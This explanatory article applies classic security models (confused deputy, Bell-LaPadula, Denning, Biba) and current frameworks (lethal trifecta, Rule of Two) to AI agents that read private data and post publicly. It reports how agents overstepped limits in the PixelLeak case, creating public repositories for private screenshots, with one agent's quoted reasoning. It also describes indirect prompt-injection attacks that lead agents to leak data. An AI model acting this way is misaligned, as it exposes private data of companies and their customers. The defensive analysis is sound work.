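# Trust boundaries for AI agents that can read private data and communicate publicly

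## What is a trust boundary, and why do AI agents blur it?

A trust boundary is a line that data or instructions should cross only after a check, because the people on each side have different rights. One such line separates a company's staff from the public, and another may separate its engineers from the rest of its staff. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools to read data and take actions, often over many steps. Companies connect agents to code repositories, support tickets, chat channels and document stores, and many of those agents can also post comments, send messages or open web pages. An agent that can read on one side of a boundary and write on the other can carry private data across. This can happen because an outsider has planted instructions in something the agent reads, but it can also happen without an attacker.

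The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, offers a working definition of an agent as software that uses outside tools to work towards a goal "on behalf of a user". This definition refers to a single user, but companies often give one agent to a whole staff, which causes much of the trouble with trust boundaries.

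### Tools, access tokens and MCP

On its own, a language model only produces text. A tool is a function that the surrounding software can run for the model, such as searching a repository, fetching a ticket or posting a comment. The software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a request that names it and fills in the inputs. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text given to the model, which then generates its next step. One run may repeat this loop dozens of times.

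The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. A company such as GitHub or Slack can publish an MCP server, a program that offers its tools, and any agent application that supports the standard can connect to it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts over 950 servers in the directory for the company's Claude models. MCP lets the model decide when to call a tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that applications show users a tool's inputs before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Exfiltration means moving data to someone not entitled to it, which an agent can do by accident. An application can skip both safeguards and still comply with the standard.

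A tool that opens a private repository also needs credentials, usually an access token. This is a secret string that the software sends with each request and the service accepts as proof of someone's rights. (It is unrelated to the "tokens" that language models process, which are short pieces of text.) On GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, a personal access token carries the rights of the person who created it, except any that person chose to withhold. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the older "classic" kind can access every repository its owner can, while the newer fine-grained kind lets the owner pick individual repositories.

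GitHub recommends the newer kind of token, which always includes read access to every public repository on the site. An agent that holds one can therefore always read text written by strangers. The newer tokens also cannot yet be used to contribute to public repositories where their owner is not a member, so a developer who wants an agent to help on outside open-source projects has a reason to go back to a classic token. Unless the developer chooses its permissions carefully, the classic token also gives the agent access to private repositories.

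An agent's read scope is everything its credentials allow it to read during a run. People tend to set it once, for the most demanding task they have in mind, and the agent keeps it for every other task.

### One sequence of text

Whatever a tool returns goes into the model's context, the single sequence of text from which the model produces its next words. The context also contains the developer's instructions and the user's request, and may include source code from a private repository or a stranger's comment. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that data and instructions are not different kinds of thing inside the model, where "there is only ever 'next token'". Google's security researchers similarly concede that current models "do not provide rigorous separation between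 constituent parts of a prompt" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, 2025).

Developers label the parts of a model's input and train models to give some parts priority over others. David C sees these methods as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it. They reduce the problem, but developers have to measure by how much, so the protection is much weaker than in ordinary software.

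When a passage is copied into an AI agent's context, the information about who wrote it and who was allowed to read it can get lost. For example, a private repository has a list of permitted readers, but a paragraph copied from it has no such list unless someone has built software to attach one.

### A boundary in ordinary software

Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" mainly when they diagram a system before attacking or defending it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes the boundary as a logical construct that separates areas with different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* gives firewalls, connections to third-party services and the parts of a system that only administrators can use as examples. The term has been in textbooks for a little over twenty years. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, the 2002 edition of *Writing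 Secure Code*, a standard manual, doesn't mention it, but the 2003 edition has a well-formed definition.

When a customer of an online shop types an order number into a box, the shop's server looks the order up in a database. A trust boundary runs between the customer's browser and the server, since anybody can type anything into the box. At that boundary, the server confirms that the logged-in customer may see the order. It also passes the typed text to the database as a parameter, a value that the database never interprets as a command.

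Sites that omitted the second check were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into the box and the database runs it. David C recalls that these attacks peaked around 2010, and that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults, which have made them rare. Parameters prevent SQL injection because the database keeps the command separate from the value, whatever the value contains, but an agent's context has no equivalent way to keep instructions separate from data.

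### Why access control is not enough

The example from here on is a small company with 200 employees, 40 of them engineers, that keeps text in four places. One agent serves the whole company, so its access tokens let it read and write in all four.

| Place | Who may read it | Who may write there |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository | Anyone | Anyone, in issues and comments |
| Private repository | The 40 engineers | The 40 engineers |
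| Slack channel | All 200 employees | All 200 employees |
| Support ticket | The customer and 15 support staff | The customer and 15 support staff |

Suppose a member of the public asks in the public repository why the software crashes on start-up. The agent finds the cause in the private repository and posts an answer that quotes a few lines of private code. GitHub checks the read and the write separately and allows both, because the agent's token covers both repositories. Code that only 40 people were entitled to see is now public, even though no access rule was broken.

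Access control determines whether a given account may open a given resource. The company also needed to check whether a particular text could be shared with a particular audience, and no part of its system did that. Its 40 engineers have the same permissions as the agent, since they can read the private code and comment in public. The company gets away with this because engineers mostly remember where they learned something and have jobs to lose. Neither safeguard is an access rule, so an agent doesn't acquire them when it is given an engineer's permissions.

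MCP does not close the gap, and parts of its design make the gap harder to see. Its authorization rules (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which are optional, require each server to accept only access tokens issued for that server. This sound practice protects each service separately. MCP's architecture also prevents servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into other servers, so a server that posts a public comment has no way to detect that the text came from a private repository. Only the host, the application that runs the model and gathers text from all the servers, can detect this, and its developer decides whether it checks.

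Older identity systems have a related weakness. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the usual login and permission standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated principal, meaning the person or organisation whose instructions the software is meant to follow. The example company's agent works for an engineer at 10:00 and a support worker at 10:05. If it uses one account for both, its requests to other services appear to come from the same caller.

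### The confused deputy

Programmers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a story he called nearly true, set about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so staff gave it a special permission, a "home files license", to write in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.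 The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user had no right to access the billing file, and the compiler didn't need it to do its job. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources". Some of its rights came from the person who ran it and others from the company, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for each job.

The compiler example maps fairly directly onto an agent. The agent is the compiler, and its access token, which someone granted for a legitimate task, is the compiler's special permission. The user is anyone whose text the agent acts on. The billing file is the private repository, which the agent can open but the requester cannot. GitHub and Slack are the operating system. They check the agent's permissions, but not whose request it is carrying out.

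Hardy found a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could not refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. A ban on SYSX would have blocked people with proper access to it, and a list of sensitive files would have needed an update whenever someone added a file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are single objects that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would not have a capability for them.

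Hardy's remedy, capabilities, would help with agents, but it controls only which files a program may access and on whose authority, not what the program may write in them. An engineer at the example company can legitimately hold one capability to read the private repository and another to write to the public one. An agent given both can still copy the contents of the private repository into the public one.

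Tymshare's user could choose only where the output went, because the compiler's code was fixed. The agent's case is worse, because text that an agent reads can influence which tool it calls, what it looks up and where it posts. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He thinks programmers can repair a classic confused deputy but can only make a language model's confusion less likely and less harmful.

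### Indirect prompt injection

When an outsider causes that confusion on purpose, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and Greshake, Endres and colleagues named the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or emails for a model, anyone who can write those pages or emails can attack the model without access to the application itself. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, on code-completion tools and on test applications of their own. They also anticipated agents that read a person's email, hold that person's data and can send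 mail.

The models they attacked are long out of date, but the definition still applies. David C illustrates it with a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. In the example company, anyone can write in the public repository's issues, and any customer can write in a ticket. Both are untrusted content, meaning text that someone without authority over the agent could have written. Researchers have used such content to extract private code from agents on GitHub. Willison calls the combination of conditions that permits this the "lethal trifecta".

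People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, so Willison (2024) published definitions to separate them. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, reproduces these definitions: jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection depends on an application joining trusted and untrusted text. The jailbreaker is usually the user, whereas in indirect injection the user is the victim. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still be open to injection, because an attacker who wants private code may only need the agent to summarise a file and post the summary, both ordinary requests.

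An agent can leak private data by mistake, without an attacker. In a hypothetical example from the Google paper Willison discusses, a user tells an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike. The crash report in the public repository led to a similar mistake when the agent tried to help with a sincere question and posted private code. A filter for malicious instructions would have found none, but a check that compared the 40 people allowed to read the code with the audience for the reply would have stopped the post, with or without planted instructions.

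## When can private data reach people who may not see it?

The check that the example company lacked amounts to a secrecy rule. An agent may write to a channel only if everyone in the channel's audience is entitled to read every source that could have shaped the output. In symbols, for an output o:

Audience(o) ⊆ ⋂ Readers(s), over all sources s in scope

Audience(o) is the set of people who can observe the output o, and Readers(s) is the set of people entitled to see the source s. The symbol ⋂ takes the intersection of the Readers sets, which contains only the people entitled to see every source, and ⊆ means "is contained in". An output breaks the rule if even one person in its audience is not entitled to see every source.

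The words "could have shaped" are deliberately broad. The model works from its whole context, so a reader of the finished comment can't reliably tell which passages influenced it. A private file may change an answer without being quoted in it. The safest list of sources is therefore the agent's whole read scope, because the agent might open any of it during a run. Anyone who can see the permission settings can then check the rule before the agent starts. Some designs count only what the agent has opened so far, which permits more but needs software that tracks labels while the agent works. The examples below use the whole read scope.

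If an agent keeps notes between runs, those notes are also a source of private data. Only people allowed to see everything that went into the notes should be able to read them, and after a few weeks in a busy company there may be no such person.

### Bell, LaPadula and the *-property

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave a mathematical model of how people with different security clearances could share one computer, a problem that the research organisation MITRE was studying for the US Air Force. The model has subjects, which are running programs acting for users, and objects, which are mostly files. Every subject and object has a level, such as "secret", and a set of need-to-know categories, such as the names of projects. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's and its categories include all of the file's.

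They called a state a "compromise" if any program's access to a file fails either test. They then proved that a system that starts without a compromise never reaches one, provided that levels and categories stay fixed and every new access passes both tests. The proof is a short induction. If the current state is not a compromise and the next step adds only accesses that pass both tests, the next state is not a compromise either.

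That theorem covers who has access to which file. It assumes that each file's label is accurate, but writing to a file can make its label wrong. Near the end of the paper, Bell and LaPadula considered a program with permission to append to a file. If the program appends something more highly classified than the file, someone cleared for the file but not for the new material can read both. The computer would allow this because it checks the reader's clearance against the file's old label. The example company's agent did much the same when it quoted private code in a public comment.

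The second volume of the series added a rule against this, the "*-property" (pronounced "star property"), which later writers often shorten to "no write down". *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), the third volume, revisited the argument for it. A program that can read one file and write to a less highly classified one might copy from the first into the second. The second file's label would then no longer match its contents, and the system could no longer control who saw them. The system must therefore refuse that combination of accesses. Because the rule is based on what the program could do, the computer never has to inspect what the program actually writes.

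In the refined version, each program has a current level. A program may read files at or below that level and append to files at or above it. Any file it both reads and changes must be exactly at that level.

In the same volume, Bell wrote that the property stops untrusted programs from degrading the system "by mistake", for example through a bug or an unexpected side-effect, so the rule covers accidents as well as spying. He also allowed trusted subjects, which are programs exempt from the property, but only after someone had demonstrated that they would not mix information of different levels. Someone might be able to demonstrate this for a small program with fixed code. Nobody has a way to do so for a language model, whose behaviour depends on the text it reads, so by Bell's standard an AI agent is an untrusted program.

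### Denning's lattice

Military levels are ranked, with secret above unclassified, but a company's groups mostly aren't. Engineers and support staff, for example, can each read things that the other group can't. The need-to-know categories already allowed for some of this. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) offered a general account, meant as a unifying view of all systems that restrict information flow.

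A policy in her model consists of a finite set of security classes, a relation that determines from which classes information may flow into which others, and an operation that takes two classes and gives the class of anything made from both. Under a few mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a single least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both. This makes the model usable because a text always has one definite level of restriction, however many sources go into it.

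The secrecy rule follows from this if each class is a set of permitted readers. Information may flow from one class to another if every reader in the second is also in the first. The class for text made from two sources is the set of people who may read both, which is the intersection in the formula. The least restrictive class contains everyone, and the most restrictive contains no one.

### The example company, worked through

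The table below applies the rule to the company's four places. It assumes that no engineer is also on the support staff. The last four columns are the places where the agent may write.

| What the agent can read | Who is entitled to all of it | Public repository | Slack channel | Private repository | Support ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository | Anyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
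| Slack channel | 200 employees | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Private repository | 40 engineers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Support ticket | The customer and 15 support staff | No | No | No | Yes |
| Private repository and Slack channel | 40 engineers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Slack channel and support ticket | 15 support staff | No | No | No | No |
| Private repository and support ticket | Nobody | No | No | No | No |
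| All four | Nobody | No | No | No | No |

The agent in this example can read both the private repository and the all-staff Slack channel. The 40 engineers are all among the 200 employees, so the intersection of the two audiences is the 40 engineers, and the agent may write only where no one else can see. It may write to the private repository or send a direct message to one engineer. It may not post in the Slack channel, even though it can read the channel and the person asking a question there may well be an engineer, because an answer drawn from private code would be visible to 160 colleagues with no right to see the code.

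Giving an agent another source to read can shrink the group of people allowed to see everything it can read, but can never enlarge it. Each extra read permission may therefore reduce the number of places where the agent can write without exposing private data. Companies seldom consider this when they give an agent broad access in case it proves useful.

The company's actual agent reads all four places, so the rule bars it from writing in any of them. It also may not send a private message to an engineer, because the engineer isn't entitled to see the ticket. Bell and LaPadula foresaw something like this in 1973, when they noted that their theorem would hold for a system whose rules never let users access any information, which would be secure but useless.

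The solution is to use several agents with narrower access. An engineering agent could read the public repository, the Slack channel and the private repository, and write in the private repository. A support agent could read the public repository and one ticket, and reply in that ticket. It would have to be limited to one ticket per run, because only the 15 support staff may see tickets from two different customers. If the agent read both tickets, a reply to either customer would break the rule. A third agent, for the public, would read only the public repository.

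Under this arrangement, the public agent loses the ability that made the original agent worth having, which was finding the cause of a crash in the private code. An engineer would have to spend time reading the engineering agent's explanation and deciding what to post. That decision is a declassification, a deliberate and authorised release to a wider audience.

### PixelLeak: a leak without an attacker

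*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, describes what appear to be accidental leaks. Glow's researchers found more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories, posted from the accounts of developers at more than 300 organisations.

Each case that Glow investigated began with an ordinary request. A developer asked a coding agent to change something visible in a piece of software and to provide before-and-after screenshots showing reviewers that the change worked. Reviewers would see the screenshots in the pull request, the page where developers discuss a proposed change before accepting it.

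People add a picture to a pull request by dragging it into the browser. Coding agents mostly work through typed commands, and GitHub's command-line program previously "only wrote text" (GitHub, 2026). In *How to programmatically upload attachments to GitHub Issues, Pull Requests, and Comments*, Sheldon (2026) described this as a long-standing annoyance for developers who wanted to automate screenshots. He had just learned of an upload route that worked, but it was unofficial and undocumented, and he couldn't tell whether it was new or whether GitHub intended it.

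Agents created new public repositories, put screenshots there and linked to them from private pull requests, so anyone could see the images, not just the reviewers. In 93% of cases, the repository was under an employee's own username, outside the part of GitHub that the employer controls. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent that had checked a fix to an internal billing screen published screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

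At one software vendor, agents serving several engineers began using the workaround to publish screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had it as a "skill" (saved instructions that an agent loads for a type of task) and were applying it to every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

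Glow also reproduced the behaviour in its own lab. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. They gave it a private repository containing a Minesweeper game and asked it to change the header colour and show the result. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that GitHub fetches linked images without logging in, so a picture stored in the private repository would appear broken to reviewers. The only way to meet the requirements, it wrote, "was to host the PNGs elsewhere, so I created a new public repo".

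A request to let the reviewers see the pictures means that the audience must include the reviewers. The secrecy rule means that it must not include anyone who isn't allowed to read the private material. The developers made the request and took the rule for granted, as they would with a colleague. Putting the pictures in a public repository fulfills the request but breaks the rule, because anyone can see them.

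The case also shows how easily an organisation can get the two lists wrong. A list of sources that included only repositories would have missed the billing screen, which was part of a running program that held real customer records. Few people who let an agent create repositories would have counted that as an output channel, let alone thought of less obvious ones, such as a web address that the agent requests.

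### How far to trust the numbers

The mechanism is well supported, since GitHub confirms that the upload function was missing and the lab run shows an agent taking the route that Glow describes. The evidence for the totals is weaker. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, pointed out that Glow sells software for controlling AI agents and has not published how it found or counted the images. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, took the figures from Glow's report, so the press coverage is not an independent count.

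The one check so far is partial. It covers an open-source program called gitshot, whose default setting is to store the screenshots in a repository that anyone can see. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running it. According to Heaton, the news site The Hacker News looked independently and found about 130 public repositories that gitshot had created. This fits with Glow's figure of more than 100 public accounts leaking through the tool, but most of the sample remains unchecked.

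It is also not always clear who made the mistake in the Gitshot leaks. Glow reports that at several large organisations the agent found the tool by itself. Elsewhere, a developer may have installed it, perhaps without reading the documentation's warning that the repository is public. Those leaks would be just as harmful, but they would be evidence more about a tool's default setting than about agents' judgement.

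Nobody can work out a leak rate from these figures either, because Glow looked for leaks and gives no count of the times an agent met the same obstacle and told the developer that it couldn't attach the picture. The lab run doesn't help much, as it involved one model on one task. The task also seems to have required that the repository contain only a single web page, which ruled out some alternatives. Glow calls the agent's reasoning representative of many affected organisations, which may be true, but a single run can't establish that. The safer conclusion is that leaks happened at many organisations without an attacker at any of them.

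GitHub added image uploads to its command-line program on 1 September 2026, about a week before Glow began contacting the organisations. GitHub says the feature is also meant for coding agents, but it doesn't yet work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. The feature removes the reason for this workaround, but agents still have the permission that made it possible. Heaton recommends that a person approve any step that makes something public, such as creating a public repository or pushing to a personal account, and that companies enforce this through permissions rather than a request in the agent's instructions. In practice, his advice is close to the secrecy rule, because it requires a check before more people can see the data.

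### Summaries, later publication and known facts

The rule is simple enough to apply from a list of permissions, and in some cases it gives answers that look wrong.

Suppose the agent reads the private repository and posts a one-line summary in public: "This crash is fixed in the next release." No code has leaked, and most engineers would write the same sentence, but the rule forbids it because private code shaped it. A summary of any length can leak private information. A single yes or no can reveal whether the company is about to drop a product, and ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one customer among a thousand. Software can compare two lists of people, but deciding whether a sentence is harmless takes judgement about the business, and if a second language model made that decision, its reliability would be as uncertain as the first's. So the rule treats the summary like the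 source, and a person who knows the business can release it. Reviewing hundreds of such sentences a week will be tiresome, and people will be tempted to approve them unread.

A change in a repository's visibility is easier to handle when the repository becomes public. Bell and LaPadula proved a second version of their theorem in which files may move to a lower classification and people may gain clearance, and the system stays secure throughout. In the formula, opening a repository enlarges Readers(s), so any write that was permissible before remains permissible, and the agent may now quote the code anywhere. A comment that quoted the code before the change was still a leak, even though some information is secret only until its release. The software vendor in Glow's report, for example, presumably meant to make its new features public, but later than July.

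The 1973 theorem deals only with reading, but agents can also write to a repository. The engineering agent in the example may copy remarks from the all-staff Slack channel into the private repository, since all 40 engineers can read the channel. If the company later makes the repository public, the copied remarks become public too, although nobody decided to publish anything from Slack. Similarly, adding an outside contractor to the private repository lets the contractor read those remarks. Anyone who widens access to a place where agents write needs to know what the agents have written there, or at least which sources they could read.

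Restricting access is harder than widening it. If the company makes a public repository private, or an employee leaves, copies people have already made stay where they are. Bell and LaPadula reported that raising a file's classification while the system runs brought up "severe questions" about whether the resulting system would be workable, and they did not document their work on it.

The last awkward case is a fact that outsiders already know. Suppose the company's job advertisements mention which database it uses, and the agent learns the same thing from private code and repeats it in a public comment. The rule counts this as a violation, even though nobody has learned anything new. One argument for being this strict is that repetition can confirm a rumour. If a newspaper has reported that the company is about to be sold, a comment from the company's own agent is much stronger evidence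 than the newspaper's guess. The rule also does little to keep truly public facts from being shared, because an agent that can read only public sources can find the database's name in the advertisement and post it without breaking the rule. If such an agent can't find a fact, it may be less well known than people in the company assumed.

In all three cases, the rule forbids many outputs that would do no harm, so a company that applies it strictly needs some authorised way to release them.

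### When every reader is authorised

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed an account of privacy that raises a different objection, which is that the rule permits too much. She set out this account in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and in the book *Privacy in Context* (2010). People share information in settings such as a doctor's surgery, a school or a friendship, and each setting has norms about where the information may go. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. A flow that breaks the norms violates privacy, even if the recipient could have obtained the information anyway. The secrecy rule can permit such a flow because it considers only the recipient and the source.

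Suppose an employee at the example company writes in the all-staff Slack channel that she is having medical treatment and may be slow to reply for a while. Months later, her manager asks the agent for a summary of her year to help decide her pay, and the summary mentions her treatment. The rule permits this because the manager, the summary's only reader, is one of the 200 people entitled to read the channel. Most people would still think it improper, because she told her colleagues about the treatment so that they would be patient with her, and the agent supplied the information for a decision about her pay.

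The message was buried under months of other messages, which in practice protected her, even though the manager could have searched the channel personally. An agent that can search everything in seconds removes that protection without changing anyone's access rights. It can also assemble a profile from dozens of remarks that were each harmless where they first appeared.

A better reply is that Readers(s) could contain pairs of a person and a purpose instead of people alone. The manager would be on the channel's list for running the team but not for setting pay, which would block the summary in the example. The formula stays the same, and Denning's model allows this because it requires only that the classes be finite in number and combine properly. But someone has to write down the purposes for each source, and the agent's software has to determine the purpose of each request, which may mean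 relying on whatever the manager types. Once the manager has read the message for one purpose, no label can prevent its use for another.

Even then, the pairs would capture only part of what Nissenbaum describes, because norms such as "in confidence" depend on relationships and expectations that nobody writes into a permission system. The secrecy rule is best understood as a minimum. It blocks flows to people with no right to the material, which software can check, but other means are needed to decide whether the remaining flows are appropriate.

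The rule also sometimes forbids a flow that Nissenbaum's account supports. A customer who reports a crash in a support ticket would expect an engineer to see the details. But the ticket's list contains only the customer and the 15 support staff, so an agent that passes the details to the engineers breaks the rule. The list is probably too narrow here. The company can add the engineers who fix reported crashes, or have a support worker pass on the relevant lines.

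## What changes when an attacker can write what the agent reads?

A stranger who can write a bug report that the agent reads can also try to direct the agent. The secrecy rule doesn't account for this because it is based only on who may read a source. Under that rule, a bug report that everyone may read is the safest thing an agent can open. An honest question about a crash might lead the agent to reveal a few lines of private code, but an attacker can aim for the most valuable file in the agent's read scope, choose where the agent posts it, and try again with different wording if the first attempt fails.

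### The conditions for theft

A person p may be able to steal a source t through an agent if all of these are true:

- p ∈ Writers(s), for some source s that the agent reads
- p ∉ Readers(t), although the agent can read t
- p ∈ Audience(o), for some output o that the agent can produce

Writers(s) is the set of people who can put text into s. The conditions are that the attacker can write something the agent reads, has no right to read the target, and can observe something the agent does. They make theft possible but not certain, since the model may not act on the planted text.

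The example company's original agent reads and writes in all four places, so it meets the conditions for many people. Anyone can comment in the public repository and watch for the reply. A customer can do the same through a support ticket. The 160 employees who aren't engineers also meet the conditions, because they can't open the private repository but can write in the Slack channel and see whatever the agent posts in Slack.

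If the company removes one condition for a particular person, that person can no longer steal through the agent. Accidental leaks can continue, because they need no attacker and can reach anyone in the audience:

- If the agent reads nothing that outsiders wrote, it can still publish private material while doing an honest task, as the coding agents in the PixelLeak case did.
- If outsiders can't see any of its output, it can still quote private code to 160 colleagues in Slack.
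- If it reads only the public repository and the Slack channel, a dishonest employee has nothing to steal, but the agent may still repeat a Slack message to a customer.

An agent that can read only public text has no secrets to leak, by theft or by accident.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes these same conditions. It warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally "in a way that could be used to steal your data". The attacker gets in through the untrusted content, targets the private data, and observes the external communication.

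Unlike the trifecta, which describes an agent, the theft conditions describe a person, and all of them must hold for the same person or for people working together. The difference matters for insiders. For example, a dishonest salesperson could get at the code through an agent that reads the private repository and the Slack channel and posts only in Slack. Someone who checks for the trifecta with outsiders in mind would probably approve that agent.

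Willison listed 14 products or features in which he had seen this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. Vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way the data got out. But a user who connects tools from several companies can recreate the combination, and no single vendor can fix that. Willison was also suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. An attacker can keep looking for the other 5%, and he called 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security.

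Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how common the tools needed for such an attack are. They assume an attacker who can plant text in something the agent will fetch and who controls an inbox or web server to receive the data, but who can't break into any of the software. Of the 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers they examined, they found 1,062 tools and 370 servers that such an attacker could exploit. Many of these tools are harmless alone but can be dangerous together, such as when one agent has a tool that fetches web pages, another that reads local files and another that sends email. Zhao and colleagues released their core code, so others can check the method. Their count covers the tools available but doesn't show how often people connect a dangerous combination to one agent.

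In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make. Willison (2026), in the blog collection *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, welcomed it and repeated his advice from a year earlier that the only solution is to remove one of the three parts. He thought the ability to send data out was "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making the system much less useful. Planted text can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and make its answers wrong.

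### Biba's integrity model

Keeping an agent from sending private data out doesn't help if the attacker wants to damage something. The example company's proposed engineering agent satisfies the secrecy rule because it writes only in the private repository. But it also reads the public repository, so a stranger's comment there could lead it to change private code.

Military researchers met the same problem soon after Bell and LaPadula's work. Kenneth Biba's 1977 MITRE report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, gives an example of two requirements that a single security level can't express. Many unimportant programs need to read a database of interstate transport routes, so it can't be secret. But hardly anyone should be able to change it, because logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency.

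Biba therefore gave programs and files a second label, an integrity level. A file's level reflects how much damage sabotaging it could cause, and a program's level reflects how trustworthy its user is. Under his strict integrity policy, a program may read only files at its own level or higher, and may change only files at its own level or lower. Both rules reverse Bell and LaPadula's, and Biba called his policy the "dual" of theirs. It keeps doubtful text from flowing up into trusted files, whereas theirs keeps secrets from flowing down to people without clearance.

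This works because each permitted read or write moves text to a place with the same integrity level or a lower one. No chain of programs and files can therefore carry text above the level where it started.

Restricting what programs can read can help protect a file from unwanted changes. An attacker who can't change the file may still be able to write something that a trusted program reads, and the program then does the damage. Biba compared this to poisoning someone's food rather than attacking them with a knife. In indirect prompt injection, the agent is the trusted program, and the attacker writes text that it reads.

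For the example company, the integrity rule can also use lists of people in place of levels:

⋃ Writers(s) ⊆ Writers(d), over all sources s in scope

Here d is the place where the agent writes, and the union ⋃ contains everyone who can write in at least one source the agent reads. The agent may write in d only if everyone in that union could have written there without its help. The table compares this rule with the secrecy rule for an agent that reads only one place.

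| What the agent reads | Where the secrecy rule lets it write | Where the integrity rule lets it write | Where both let it write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public repository | All four places | Public repository | Public repository |
| Slack channel | Slack channel, private repository | Slack channel, public repository | Slack channel |
| Private repository | Private repository | Private repository, Slack channel, public repository | Private repository |
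| Support ticket | That ticket | That ticket, public repository | That ticket |

An agent that obeys both rules can write only in the place it reads. If it reads any two of the places, it can't write anywhere, because the same people can read and write in each place, and no two places have the same list of people. A useful agent usually connects places, so the company will need exceptions, such as allowing a proposed change to the private code after an engineer reads it and takes responsibility for it.

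Biba also described two looser policies. His ring policy restricts only what a program can change and leaves the program to judge what it reads. An access token works roughly this way, but a language model can't be relied on to judge what it reads. Under his low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and it can't change anything above that level. Biba found this "rather disagreeable" because a program could lock itself out of files it needed, and the only remedy was to restart it. Restarting an AI agent gives it an empty context, which a rule that Meta published in 2025 relies on.

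### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses theft and damage together. It is meant to apply until research provides a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Until then, an agent must have no more than two of these properties "within a session":

- Property A: the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs".
- Property B: the agent "can have access to sensitive systems or private data".
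- Property C: the agent "can change state or communicate externally".

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or an account. A new session starts with a fresh context window, without any text from the previous session. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent may still do it, but at a minimum, a person must approve its actions or the developer must have "another reliable means of validation".

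Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail, can look through the user's whole inbox, and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam email could instruct it to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Meta suggests three ways to prevent this:

- Remove A by processing mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends.
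- Remove B by keeping real data away from the agent, for instance in a test environment.
- Remove C by letting the agent write only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft.

The first would make Email-Bot useless for mail from strangers, and the second would leave it no real inbox to manage. Most people would presumably choose the third, which still lets the agent read and summarise everything.

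Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. In its example, the agent browses the internet first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens any internal systems. Planted text may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out. The order matters because an agent that opened the internal systems first would have private data in its context when it went online.

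Meta took the name from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, code may have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a small mistake can let an attacker's data corrupt the program's memory. Chromium's programmers can often solve the problem by using a safer language. Agent developers have no equivalent option, because every current language model is vulnerable to prompt injection to some extent.

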